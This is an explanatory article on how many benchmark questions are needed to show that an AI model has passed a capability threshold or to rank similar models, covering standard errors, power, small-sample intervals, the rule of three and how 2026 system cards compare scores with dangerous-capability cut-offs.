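# How many benchmark questions are needed to detect a capability threshold and to tell similar models apart

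## What a benchmark score estimates and the questions it is used to answer

An AI benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, governments and outside researchers run models on benchmarks to learn what the models can do, compare them and follow progress. The result is usually one percentage, the share of questions that a model got right. A question, also called an item, is one scored unit. It may be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software repair that an agent (a model using tools over many steps) works on for hours. A run is one attempt at an item by one model.

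Good questions are expensive, so many benchmarks are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that FrontierMath has around 300 problems, which took more than 60 expert mathematicians to produce, and that MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions. They put the cost of labelling the 510 contracts in CUAD, a legal benchmark, at about $2 million. The nine agent benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), all taken from one public leaderboard, have between 33 and 307 tasks each, while the mathematics benchmark MATH has 5,000 questions. A score of 60% on 33 tasks supports very different conclusions from a score of 60% on 5,000, even though the two look the same in a results table.

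### Why the score would change with other questions

Someone who reads that a model scored 70% on a physics benchmark mostly wants to know how well the model handles physics in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of similar questions. The true score is the model's average over that population. A different, equally good set of questions would have given a somewhat higher or lower measured score, much as two honest opinion polls taken on the same day differ by a point or two.

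*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, chance in which questions were chosen typically moves each count by about 5. A lead of 2 is therefore weak evidence that the second model is better.

A model's score also varies between runs. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. The resulting spread in scores is called within-question variance. Suppose a model always solves four of ten questions, never solves another four, and solves each of the remaining two on half of its runs. Its long-run average is 5 out of 10, but a single run can score 4, 5 or 6, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The standard deviation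 is about 0.7 points.

If we draw ten new questions from a large pool with the same mix, we may get six that the model always solves, or only two. Across such draws, the score's typical distance from 5 grows to 1.6. The added spread comes from between-question variance, which is the variation in how likely the model is to solve each question.

The model's average chance of success, p, is 0.5 here. The between-question variance is the average squared distance of each question's own success chance from p. Eight questions are 0.5 away from p and two are exactly at p, which gives 8 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.20. The within-question variance is the average, over questions, of the success chance times the failure chance. This product is 0.25 for the two questions at p and zero for the other eight, which gives 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05. The two variances add up to 0.25, which equals p(1 − p). This holds for any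 mix of questions, as long as the model has one run per question and each run either passes or fails. An evaluator can therefore work out the total uncertainty from the score alone, without knowing how it splits between the two variances.

The invented mix is fairly close to what Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, variance between questions made up roughly three quarters of a single run's total variance.

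That share is specific to one benchmark and one set of settings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, estimated how much variation came from question choice and how much from run-to-run chance for 22 models on three benchmarks. The models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. According to NIST's summary of the report, the models were more consistent from run to run on each table question than on each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, question choice was the larger source of variation at a low "temperature" (the setting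 that controls how randomly a model picks its words) and run-to-run chance was the larger source at a high one, though the total variation hardly changed.

### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that the measurement estimates. For n independent questions, one run each, Miller gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 200 questions and 50% correct, the standard error is √(0.25 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, on each side of the score, from 43% to 57%. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

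| Questions | Standard error at 50% correct | 95% interval | Standard error at 90% correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | ± 13.9 | 4.2 points | ± 8.3 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | ± 6.9 | 2.1 points | ± 4.2 |
| 800 | 1.8 points | ± 3.5 | 1.1 points | ± 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ± 1.4 | 0.4 points | ± 0.8 |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions only halve it. Scores near 0% or 100% have smaller standard errors than scores in the middle because results vary less from question to question.

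The formula assumes that questions are independent, but five questions about one reading passage provide less information than five questions about five passages. It also works badly on small benchmarks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The interval also has zero width when a model gets everything right, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which pulls the centre slightly towards 50% and always stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian equivalent. The choice of interval makes a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point for 100 right out of 200, but it matters more for 19 out of 20.

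### These questions, or questions like these

So far the true score has meant average performance over a wider population of questions. NIST AI 800-3 calls this generalized accuracy and defines the population as all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The true score can also mean performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, which the report calls benchmark accuracy. The same percentage estimates both, but its uncertainty is different for each. Both include within-question variance, but only generalized accuracy also includes variance in difficulty between questions, because benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed from one measurement to the next.

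NIST illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard biology, chemistry and physics questions. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models can differ significantly (by more than chance would easily produce) in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Suppose two models that score near 50% each answer 200 questions once, with the same mix of settled and unsettled questions as in the ten-question example. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points as a measure of benchmark accuracy and 3.5 points as a measure of generalized accuracy. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is about 1.4 times as large, so a lead has to exceed 4.4 points to be significant on these 200 questions and 9.8 points to be significant for questions of this kind. A 6-point lead would therefore show that one model is better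 on this test, but not whether it would be better on another test of the same kind. Comparing the models question by question (a paired comparison) usually reduces the 9.8-point requirement.

An evaluator who confuses the two readings might treat five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

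The right reading depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A fixed set of questions occasionally matters in itself, and Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and a list of important open problems. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, argues that what matters is the average over all possible questions, which seems correct for most claims about what a model can do. That view relies on an idealisation, because hardly anyone draws benchmark questions at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about their own set, which consisted of the newest free problems on a programming site. From here on, the target is generalized accuracy, except where a fixed set matters in itself.

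### False positives, power and the smallest detectable gap

An interval describes an existing result. Planning a benchmark requires estimating its likely results, and this takes three more terms.

An evaluator might use the 200-question benchmark to test whether a model's true score differs from 50%, reporting a difference if the measured score is below 43% or above 57%. If the true score is exactly 50%, the measured score will fall outside those limits by chance about 5% of the time. This 5% is the false positive rate, the probability of reporting a difference that does not exist. It is "two-sided" because it counts false positives from scores that are too low as well as too high.

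Suppose instead that the true score is 57%. The gap is real, but the measured score will fall below 57% about half the time, and the evaluator will then announce nothing. Power is the probability of detecting a real gap of a stated size, and here it is only 50%. To raise it to 80%, the gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or about 10 points on this benchmark. This is the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap that the design will detect with the stated power.

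Such a test can detect smaller gaps, but it often misses them. With 200 questions, a true gap of 5 points produces a significant result only about three times in ten. "No significant difference" is therefore the expected result whether the model is at 50% or at 55%, so it is not evidence of equality.

Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use the conventional two-sided false positive rate of 5% and power of 80%, as Miller does in his worked example. They require only a guess at the variance, not any results from the model under test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sees this as their practical value, because before running an evaluation a laboratory can find out what it will be entitled to claim.

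### Three jobs for a score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using power analysis to choose the number of questions. This guide to good practice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators from ten members. It also recommends that evaluators first decide why they are running the evaluation, since every later decision depends on that. For deciding the size of a benchmark, three purposes cover most uses of scores.

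One use of a benchmark score is to decide whether a model is above a threshold, a level fixed in advance. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy against a threshold of 95%. Its leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Both the 95% threshold and the benchmark's earlier threshold of 90% lie inside that interval, so the result is undecided for either. The model may well be below 95%, but if it kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below that threshold.

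Benchmark scores are also used to estimate when models first passed a capability level, so uncertainty in the score makes the date uncertain. If the best score on a benchmark rises by 2 points a month, an uncertainty of 7 points either way becomes three and a half months either way. Dates are less certain when a benchmark is nearly too easy or too hard, because scores then change more slowly as models improve. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. There, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fixes an AI model's place on the index to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4. The essay warns against taking the exact figures seriously, partly because it assumes the same noise at every score, but under any reasonable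 assumption dates will be less certain where scores change slowly.

The remaining use of benchmark scores is to rank similar models. Here both scores being compared carry error, and the models at the top of a leaderboard tend to differ least. Among the 16 models that Zhou and colleagues ranked, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were statistically unresolved, including both pairs in the top three. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. Hardy and colleagues found that agent benchmarks rank combinations of model and scaffold far more reliably than they rank the models themselves.

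All three uses depend on the size of a gap relative to its standard error. For a threshold, the gap is the distance between the model's true score and the threshold. For a ranking, it is the difference between two models' true scores, measured against the standard error of that difference. For a date, it is how far scores move over the period the evaluator hopes to resolve. Detection becomes dependable when the gap reaches about 2.8 standard errors. On 200 questions with scores near 50%, a model 20 points above a threshold is nearly 6 standard errors above it, while a model 2 points above is only a little more than half a standard error above it. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, detecting a gap half the size takes four times as many questions, and detecting one a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many.

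## How many questions show that a model has passed a threshold

Comparing one model with a fixed threshold is the easiest of these tasks, because the threshold has no measurement error. Before running the model, the evaluator chooses the threshold, the smallest excess over it worth detecting, and the error rates, which together determine the number of questions needed.

The evaluator has to set the threshold before seeing the results. Suppose a model scores 58% on 200 questions, and the evaluator then chooses 50% as the threshold. The 95% confidence interval starts at 51%, so the score looks significantly above the threshold. But the evaluator would have chosen a different threshold if the score had been different, so the 5% false positive rate no longer applies.

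Before applying any formula for test length, testers also have to choose which kind of true score the threshold applies to. *Determining the length of a criterion-referenced test* (Wilcox, 1980) distinguishes three: the chance of answering a typical question correctly, the chance of having acquired a typical skill in the field, and a position on a scale of underlying ability. The calculations below use the first.

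The smallest excess over the threshold worth detecting depends on what someone will do with the result, so it can't be determined by statistics alone. If a developer would take the same precautions for a model that solves 52% of a set of hacking tasks as for one that solves 50%, the test doesn't need to tell them apart. If the developer would regret missing a model that solves 60%, the test should be designed to detect an excess of 10 points. The calculations here use the usual two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power.

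### The formula

The pass mark is the score 1.96 standard errors above the threshold. For 80% power, the model's true score has to exceed the threshold by the familiar 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / gap²,

where p is the threshold and both p and the gap are fractions. Before rounding, the squared bracket is 7.85. For a threshold of 50% and a gap of 10 points, n is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196.

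| True excess over a 50% threshold | Questions, two-sided test | Score needed to show a pass | Questions, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 49 | 64% | 39 |
| 10 points | 196 | 57% | 155 |
| 5 points | 785 | 53.5% | 618 |
| 2 points | 4,906 | 51.4% | 3,864 |

The normal approximation behind the formula is fairly accurate even in the top row. With 49 questions, the passing score is 32 correct answers. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 50% reaches that score about 2% of the time, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% reaches it about 81% of the time.

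Most evaluators use an existing benchmark, so it is more useful to rearrange the formula to give the smallest excess over the threshold that n questions can reliably detect. Near 50%, this is 1.4/√n. A model must therefore exceed the threshold by about 16 points on the 75 competitions of MLE-bench, 8 points on the 300 or so problems of FrontierMath, or 6 points on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified for the benchmark to reliably detect that it has passed.

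Thresholds further from 50% need somewhat fewer questions, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.21 at 70% and 0.16 at 80%. Detecting a score 10 points above a 70% threshold takes about 165 questions, and 10 points above an 80% threshold takes about 126. Close to 0% or 100%, the approximation fails and the number of questions has to be worked out differently.

A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer questions than a two-sided test. It suits an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model is above the threshold, and who will conclude nothing from a low score except that this was not shown. The one-sided test allows 5% false passes, where the two-sided test allows 2.5%, so 1.645 replaces 1.96 in the formula. The saving comes entirely from this higher rate of false passes. Switching to the one-sided test after seeing a borderline score therefore lowers the pass mark.

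These numbers all assume that the questions are independent. They can be far too low if many questions share a source. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found that 95% intervals covered the target only about half the time when 100 mathematics problems came from 10 templates.

### The zone around the threshold

The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between a model's true score and the threshold, so it rises without limit as the gap shrinks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a developer who starts to worry about a model once it scores 25% on some benchmark. Few people would hesitate over a model that scores 75%, but it is hard to say that a model at 25.1% is dangerous while one at 24.9% is harmless. By the formula, it would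 take about 1.5 million questions to show that a model at 25.1% had passed the threshold. A more realistic example in the paper is the claim that a model has passed an 80% safety threshold, which is commonly reported with only an overall figure, such as 82%. It takes about 3,100 questions to distinguish a true score of 82% from 80%.

Every benchmark therefore has a range around the threshold where it can't reliably show whether a model is above or below it. With 200 questions and a threshold of 50%, that range is about 40% to 60%. A model whose true accuracy falls inside it has a less than 80% chance of getting a significant result, and only a 5% chance if its accuracy is exactly at the threshold. Adding questions narrows the range but can't eliminate it.

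An evaluator should allow for three results. The model has passed if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and has not passed if the whole interval lies below it. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the result is undecided, and the evaluator should report it as undecided. Calling every score above 50% a pass and every other score a fail always gives a verdict, but on 200 questions this rule passes a model whose true score is 49% about 36% of the time. A model whose true score is right at the threshold passes about half the time, and a longer test does not change this.

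A 200-question test usually misses a real 5-point excess over the threshold, but people easily read "undecided" as "probably below", especially if they hoped for that answer. A plan that allows an undecided result should state beforehand what happens next, whether that is more questions, a different kind of evidence or the more cautious of the two actions. Adding questions until the interval clears the threshold is safe only if the analysis corrects for the repeated looks at the data.

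### The same problem in schools

Educational testers worked through much of this in the 1970s. *Psychometric and methodological contributions to criterion-referenced testing technology* (Eignor, 1979) traces their interest to the launch of Sputnik, after which American schools came under pressure to account for their results and to fit teaching to the individual pupil. Existing tests were norm-referenced, meaning they were designed to compare pupils with one another, so they could rank a class correctly without showing whether any pupil could do long division. In 1963, Robert Glaser called the alternative criterion-referenced measurement. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* quotes him as defining it as measurement that depends on "an absolute standard of quality". The same benchmark questions are often used in both ways, norm-referenced for a leaderboard and criterion-referenced for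 a capability threshold.

Teachers wanted a separate verdict on each skill, so each test had to be short. Jason Millman gave an early answer to how short it could be in *Passing Scores and Test Lengths for Domain-Referenced Measures* (1973). According to Eignor, Millman treated the questions on a test as a random sample of everything that could be asked about the skill. The number of correct answers then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. For a pupil with a given true score, a tester can find the chance of a wrong verdict at any test length and pass mark. But the tester has to know roughly what the pupil's true score is, which the test is meant to measure.

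Melvin Novick and Charles Lewis took up this difficulty in 1974. According to Eignor, they pointed out that some changes to the test length or the pass mark reduce errors about pupils above the standard only by increasing errors about pupils below it. Choosing well requires some idea of how many pupils are on each side and which mistake is worse. A teacher has the test result and wants the probability that the true score is above the standard, so Novick and Lewis calculated that instead of the probability of a result given a true score. The calculation requires a prior, a statement of what scores seemed plausible before the test. They published tables of test lengths for various priors and for different judgments of how serious each mistake is.

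Other work kept Millman's binomial calculation but handled the unknown true score by setting aside the pupils who are hardest to classify. S. Fhanér proposed in 1974 that testers name an "indifference zone" around the standard, within which they do not mind how the test classifies a pupil. The test then only has to be long enough to keep errors low for pupils outside the zone. Wilcox (1976), in *A Note on the Length and Passing Score of a Mastery Test*, connected this to Millman's solution and gave a search routine for the shortest adequate test. Without a zone, no test is long enough, because the worst case is a pupil exactly at the standard. The indifference zone serves the same purpose as the smallest excess worth detecting. Unlike a teacher, who has to classify every pupil, an AI evaluator can usually report that a result is undecided.

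The resulting tests were short. In *Test Length and Accuracy of Pass/Fail Decisions in CRM*, De Gruijter (1985) works through a case where pupils who know 65% of the material should fail and those who know 85% should pass.

| Questions | Right answers needed to pass | Chance that a 65% pupil passes | Chance that an 85% pupil fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 17% | 18% |
| 16 | 13 | 13% | 21% |
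| 17 | 13 | 23% | 10% |
| 18 | 14 | 19% | 12% |
| 19 | 15 | 15% | 14% |
| 20 | 16 | 12% | 17% |

If the tester accepts error rates of up to 17%, 19 questions are enough to show that a model at 85% has passed a 65% threshold. At the stricter rates used here, the formula gives 45, and the difference is due entirely to the tolerance for error. The columns are irregular because the pass mark has to be a whole number, and some test lengths have no good one. Going from 15 questions to 17, for example, raises the larger of the two error rates. Fhanér's own formula, which has the same inverse-square form as the one above, gives 16 questions at the 17% tolerance, which is three too few. De Gruijter blamed the whole-number pass mark more than the normal approximation. Anyone planning a test with fewer than about 50 questions should calculate the exact binomial error rates for a few neighbouring lengths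 and pick the best.

Narrower zones required too many questions to be practical in the classroom. Eignor describes a calculation by Hsu in which a test needed 64 questions to tell pupils who know more than 80% of the material from those who know less than 67%. Hsu required two versions of the test to classify a pupil the same way at least 80% of the time. Eignor thought it highly unlikely that anyone would write that many questions for a single teaching objective. He also considered the figure conservative, because it was calculated as if every pupil were at the edge of the zone, where mistakes are most common.

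### Intervals for small sets

The verdict also depends on how the evaluator computes the interval, and the usual method is unreliable with few questions. Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods by simulation. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For all 80,000 sets, they computed an interval by each method and counted how often it contained the true score. At every size, intervals from the normal approximation contained the true score less often than they should. The same was true of the bootstrap, which resamples the results many times and uses the spread of the resampled scores to set the interval.

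The minimum shortfall at smaller sizes is easy to calculate. When true scores are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, every count of right answers is equally likely. With 10 questions there are 11 possible counts, and two of them, none right and all right, produce an interval of zero width that misses the true score. A nominal 95% interval can therefore contain the true score at most 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. The maximum is 50% with 3 questions and about 94% with 30.

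Even spacing gives a lot of weight to very weak and very strong models. The approximation is tolerable even with 20 questions for a model whose true score is near 50%, but at a true score of 90%, the 95% interval from 20 questions contains the true score only 88% of the time.

The Wilson interval, one of the two methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, reaches 96% in that last case. The usual interval computes the standard error from the measured score, so a lucky run of right answers also makes the result look more precise. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true score that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error computed from that true score. The interval therefore lies above a threshold p when the measured score exceeds p by more than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

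A model that gets 17 of 20 questions right scores 85%. If its true score were 50%, the standard error would be 11.2 points. The measured score is 35 points higher, or 3.1 standard errors, so the model has passed a 50% threshold. If its true score were 70%, the standard error would be 10.2 points and the measured score only 1.5 standard errors higher, so 20 questions are too few to show whether this model has passed a 70% threshold. The Wilson interval runs from 64% to 95%. The usual formula gives 69% to 101%, which includes impossible scores and would wrongly support a claim that the model had passed a threshold of two thirds.

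The model would have needed 19 right answers to show that it had passed the 70% threshold, because with 18 the lower end of the interval is just under 70%. If its true score is 85%, about 73 questions would give an 80% chance of showing that it had passed.

The other recommended method is a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all true scores as equally plausible before the test. For 17 out of 20, it also runs from 64% to 95%. Its advantage is that we can use it to answer Novick and Lewis's question directly. The probability that the true score is above 70% is 91%, which is suggestive, but it would have to be above 97.5% for the whole two-sided 95% interval to lie above 70%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often described as exact, is safe but wider than necessary, at 62% to 97%.

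Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also ran simulations of small evaluations and warns against the bootstrap. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15 questions. Arawjo describes that minimum as only loosely based on the simulations, and binomial calculations still work with fewer questions, but a model then needs a true score far above the threshold to pass reliably. With 10 questions, a model must answer at least 9 correctly to clear a 50% threshold, and it needs a true score of about 92% to do so four times in five.

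### Borrowing information from other results

Some evaluations produce only a handful of results because a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical Bayesian models still give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. These models estimate an AI system's success rates in different domains together, on the assumption that the rates are related. Through this process, called partial pooling, each domain's estimate moves towards the group average, and the estimates for domains with the fewest results move furthest.

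Pooling can change whether a model is judged to have passed a threshold. As a simplified example, suppose the model with 17 right out of 20 has also taken other sets of a similar kind, and that those results carry as much weight as 20 further questions. If they point to a true score of about 85%, the combined interval runs from 73% to 94%, and the model passes the 70% threshold that was undecided before. If they point to 60%, the same 20 answers give a combined interval from 58% to 85%, and the threshold stays undecided. A real hierarchical model estimates from the data how much weight the other results deserve, but with few domains and few questions in each, that estimate depends largely on the prior.

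When each domain has few questions, a threshold verdict can depend on the prior for how much domains differ. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues analyse about 1,250 coding questions and 6,800 reasoning questions answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Their prior for the differences between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points for scores near 50%. With thousands of answers, the prior hardly matters, and the estimates are 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. With 20 answers in each domain, the same prior would make the two estimates almost equal. A model that is weak at coding might then pass a coding threshold because it did well on reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating priors openly and checking what results they imply before fitting the model. For a threshold decision, it would also be sensible to report whether a wider prior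 changes the verdict.

Pooling can also make results look less certain. Averaging all 8,000 or so answers in the Claude example gives about 78%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, which would easily pass a 75% threshold. But that average is high mainly because the reasoning sets have more questions. The hierarchical model weights the two domains equally and estimates overall performance at roughly two thirds, midway between them. Its interval is wide enough to include both domains' scores, so it doesn't settle whether overall ability passes 75%. More questions of the same two kinds would barely narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty is about how Claude would do in untested domains.

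## Thresholds where mistakes are costly or success must be near certain

Tens or hundreds of questions can be enough to determine whether a model is above or below a threshold near 50%, if the model is well away from it. A threshold near 100% requires far more questions, because even a perfect model can exceed it by only a point or two. Small tests are also a problem when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, as in a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

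### Showing that failures are rare

Suppose an insurer will let a model settle claims unsupervised only if it gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. The usual formula breaks down at perfect scores, so the evaluator needs a direct calculation. If the model fails a share f of all such questions, it gets through n independent questions without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

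(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

If a model answers n questions with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 questions with no failures, or 299 by the exact binomial calculation.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and urged every surgeon to learn it, because surgeons tended to call a technique safe when nothing had gone wrong yet. Thirty operations without a complication show only that the complication rate is probably below 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. For smaller samples, the exact equation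 still works. After 10 questions without a mistake, it gives an upper limit of 26% on the error rate, while the rule of three gives 30%.

The rule is one-sided. Under the two-sided convention used elsewhere, 3/n becomes 3.7/n and the 299 questions become 368.

A single failure raises the requirement by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Questions needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
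|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The evaluator has to pick a column before testing starts. An evaluator who plans for 299 questions with no failures, but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, gives the model a second chance to pass. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

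Models that meet the required failure rate often fail the clean-sheet test too. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake. A model would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1,340 to have an 80% chance. Giving the 0.5% model an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,940 questions, with up to 12 failures allowed. That is more than twelve times the 155 questions a one-sided test requires to detect that a model is 10 points above a 50% threshold.

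### Why 300 similar tasks are not enough

Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reached a similar number in January 2026. METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Five bands would therefore need about 1,500 tasks, nearly nine times the roughly 170 in METR's original suite.

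Even 300 tasks per band is closer to a minimum than a comfortable number. A model that succeeds exactly 99% of the time would fail about three of the 300, and the Wilson interval would run from 97.1% to 99.7%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the tasks would also have to be very short. Short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to get reliable human times for them.

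Kwa's condition that the tasks be diverse matters as much as the number of tasks. If the tasks are too alike, the benchmark can omit the kind that the model would fail in actual use. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 tasks and makes ten variants of each, and the model either handles all ten variants of a task or none. The 300 results then carry only as much information as 30, so a run with no failures shows a failure rate below 9.5% instead of below 1%. If 3% of real work is of a kind that the model always fails, a set of 30 independent tasks has a 40% chance of including none of that kind, compared with about 1 in 9,000 for a set of 300. Running the same tasks again would not add the missing kind.

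The tasks must also be nearly free of faults, because a perfect model fails a broken task too.

Few uses of AI need 99% reliability, but Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at 98% or more, when mistakes are serious and hard to check. Ruling out a 2% failure rate takes 149 tasks without a failure. That is about half as many as for a 1% failure rate, but still more than most agent benchmarks have at any one level of difficulty.

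### Which way to presume

A test for a dangerous capability usually has a threshold well below 99%. Inconclusive results are the difficulty, because the developer must still either release the model or hold it back. In practice, the evaluator presumes that the model is above or below the threshold and changes that presumption only if the test results give enough evidence against it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it published a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, meant to establish that a model is below a capability level, from "rule-in" tests, meant to establish that it has reached one. In statistical terms, a rule-out test starts from the assumption that the model may be capable, and a rule-in test from the assumption that it is not, until the results show otherwise.

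Suppose a test has 30 hacking tasks, each run once, and a threshold of 50%. A model whose true score is exactly 50% would solve 21 or more tasks about 2% of the time, and 9 or fewer about 2% of the time. Only those results can overturn a presumption at the usual two-sided 5% level.

| Tasks solved out of 30 | Verdict if presumed below the threshold | Verdict if presumed above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Below | Below |
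| 10 to 20 | Below | Above |
| 21 to 30 | Above | Above |

A model that solves 12 of the 30 questions scores 40%, with an interval from 25% to 58%, so its true rate could be on either side of the 50% threshold. A developer that presumes the model is below the threshold until shown otherwise releases it without extra safeguards, while one that presumes it is above adds them. The same is true of every score from 10 to 20 correct answers.

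The presumption also determines which mistake is likely with a small test. If a model's true score is 60%, it is over the threshold, but a developer who presumes it is below will miss it 82% of the time with the 30-task test. If the developer presumes it is above, the test will almost never clear it, but will also fail to clear a harmless model with a true score of 40% about 82% of the time. A model then needs a true score of about 25% to have an 80% chance of being cleared.

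A developer who presumes that models are safe has little reason to build a longer test, since a shorter one raises fewer alarms. A five-task test can never raise one, because a model with a true score of 50% would get all five tasks right about 3% of the time, which is above the 2.5% limit. If the developer must instead presume that models are unsafe, a five-task test can never clear a model, so the developer has a strong reason to pay for more tasks.

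Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that missing a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious consequences. An overly strict test restricts useful models unnecessarily, and people may stop trusting it by the time a real risk appears. Neither presumption is right for every test, but a rough estimate of how bad each mistake would be is often enough to choose between them. With the uniform prior used earlier for small sets, 12 right out of 30 leaves a 14% probability that the true score is above 50%. Adding safeguards is then the better choice if a missed danger is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary precaution. The ratio is surely much higher than six for help with mass-casualty weapons, but it may well be lower for writing mediocre spam.

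Published judgments about the worst dangers may still lean towards finding that a model has not crossed the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay from June 2026, attributes this to the fact that developers cannot ethically let a model help make a real biological weapon, so all the evidence concerns parts of the process. A developer needs evidence about nearly every step to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one weak or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it has not. The essay notes that this can happen without any bad faith.

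### What recent system cards report

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that most developers' safety policies describe dangerous levels of capability and compare them with test results. Three of Anthropic's 2026 system cards give enough detail to examine the arithmetic behind this comparison: those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, published in the same month, and the one for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September.

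| Model | Test | Size | Cut-off | Score | Interval given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Hard software repairs | 45 tasks, 10 runs | above 22.5 solved | 21.24 | No |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Hard software repairs | 45 tasks, 10 runs | above 22.5 solved | 21.7 | No |
| Opus 4.6 | AI research, suite 2 | A handful of research areas | 0.60 | 0.6124 | No |
| Opus 4.6 | Virology, influenza | 1 long task, best of 5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | No |
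| Mythos 5.1 | Virology | 2 long tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | Virology questions with images | One question set | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.58 | Yes |
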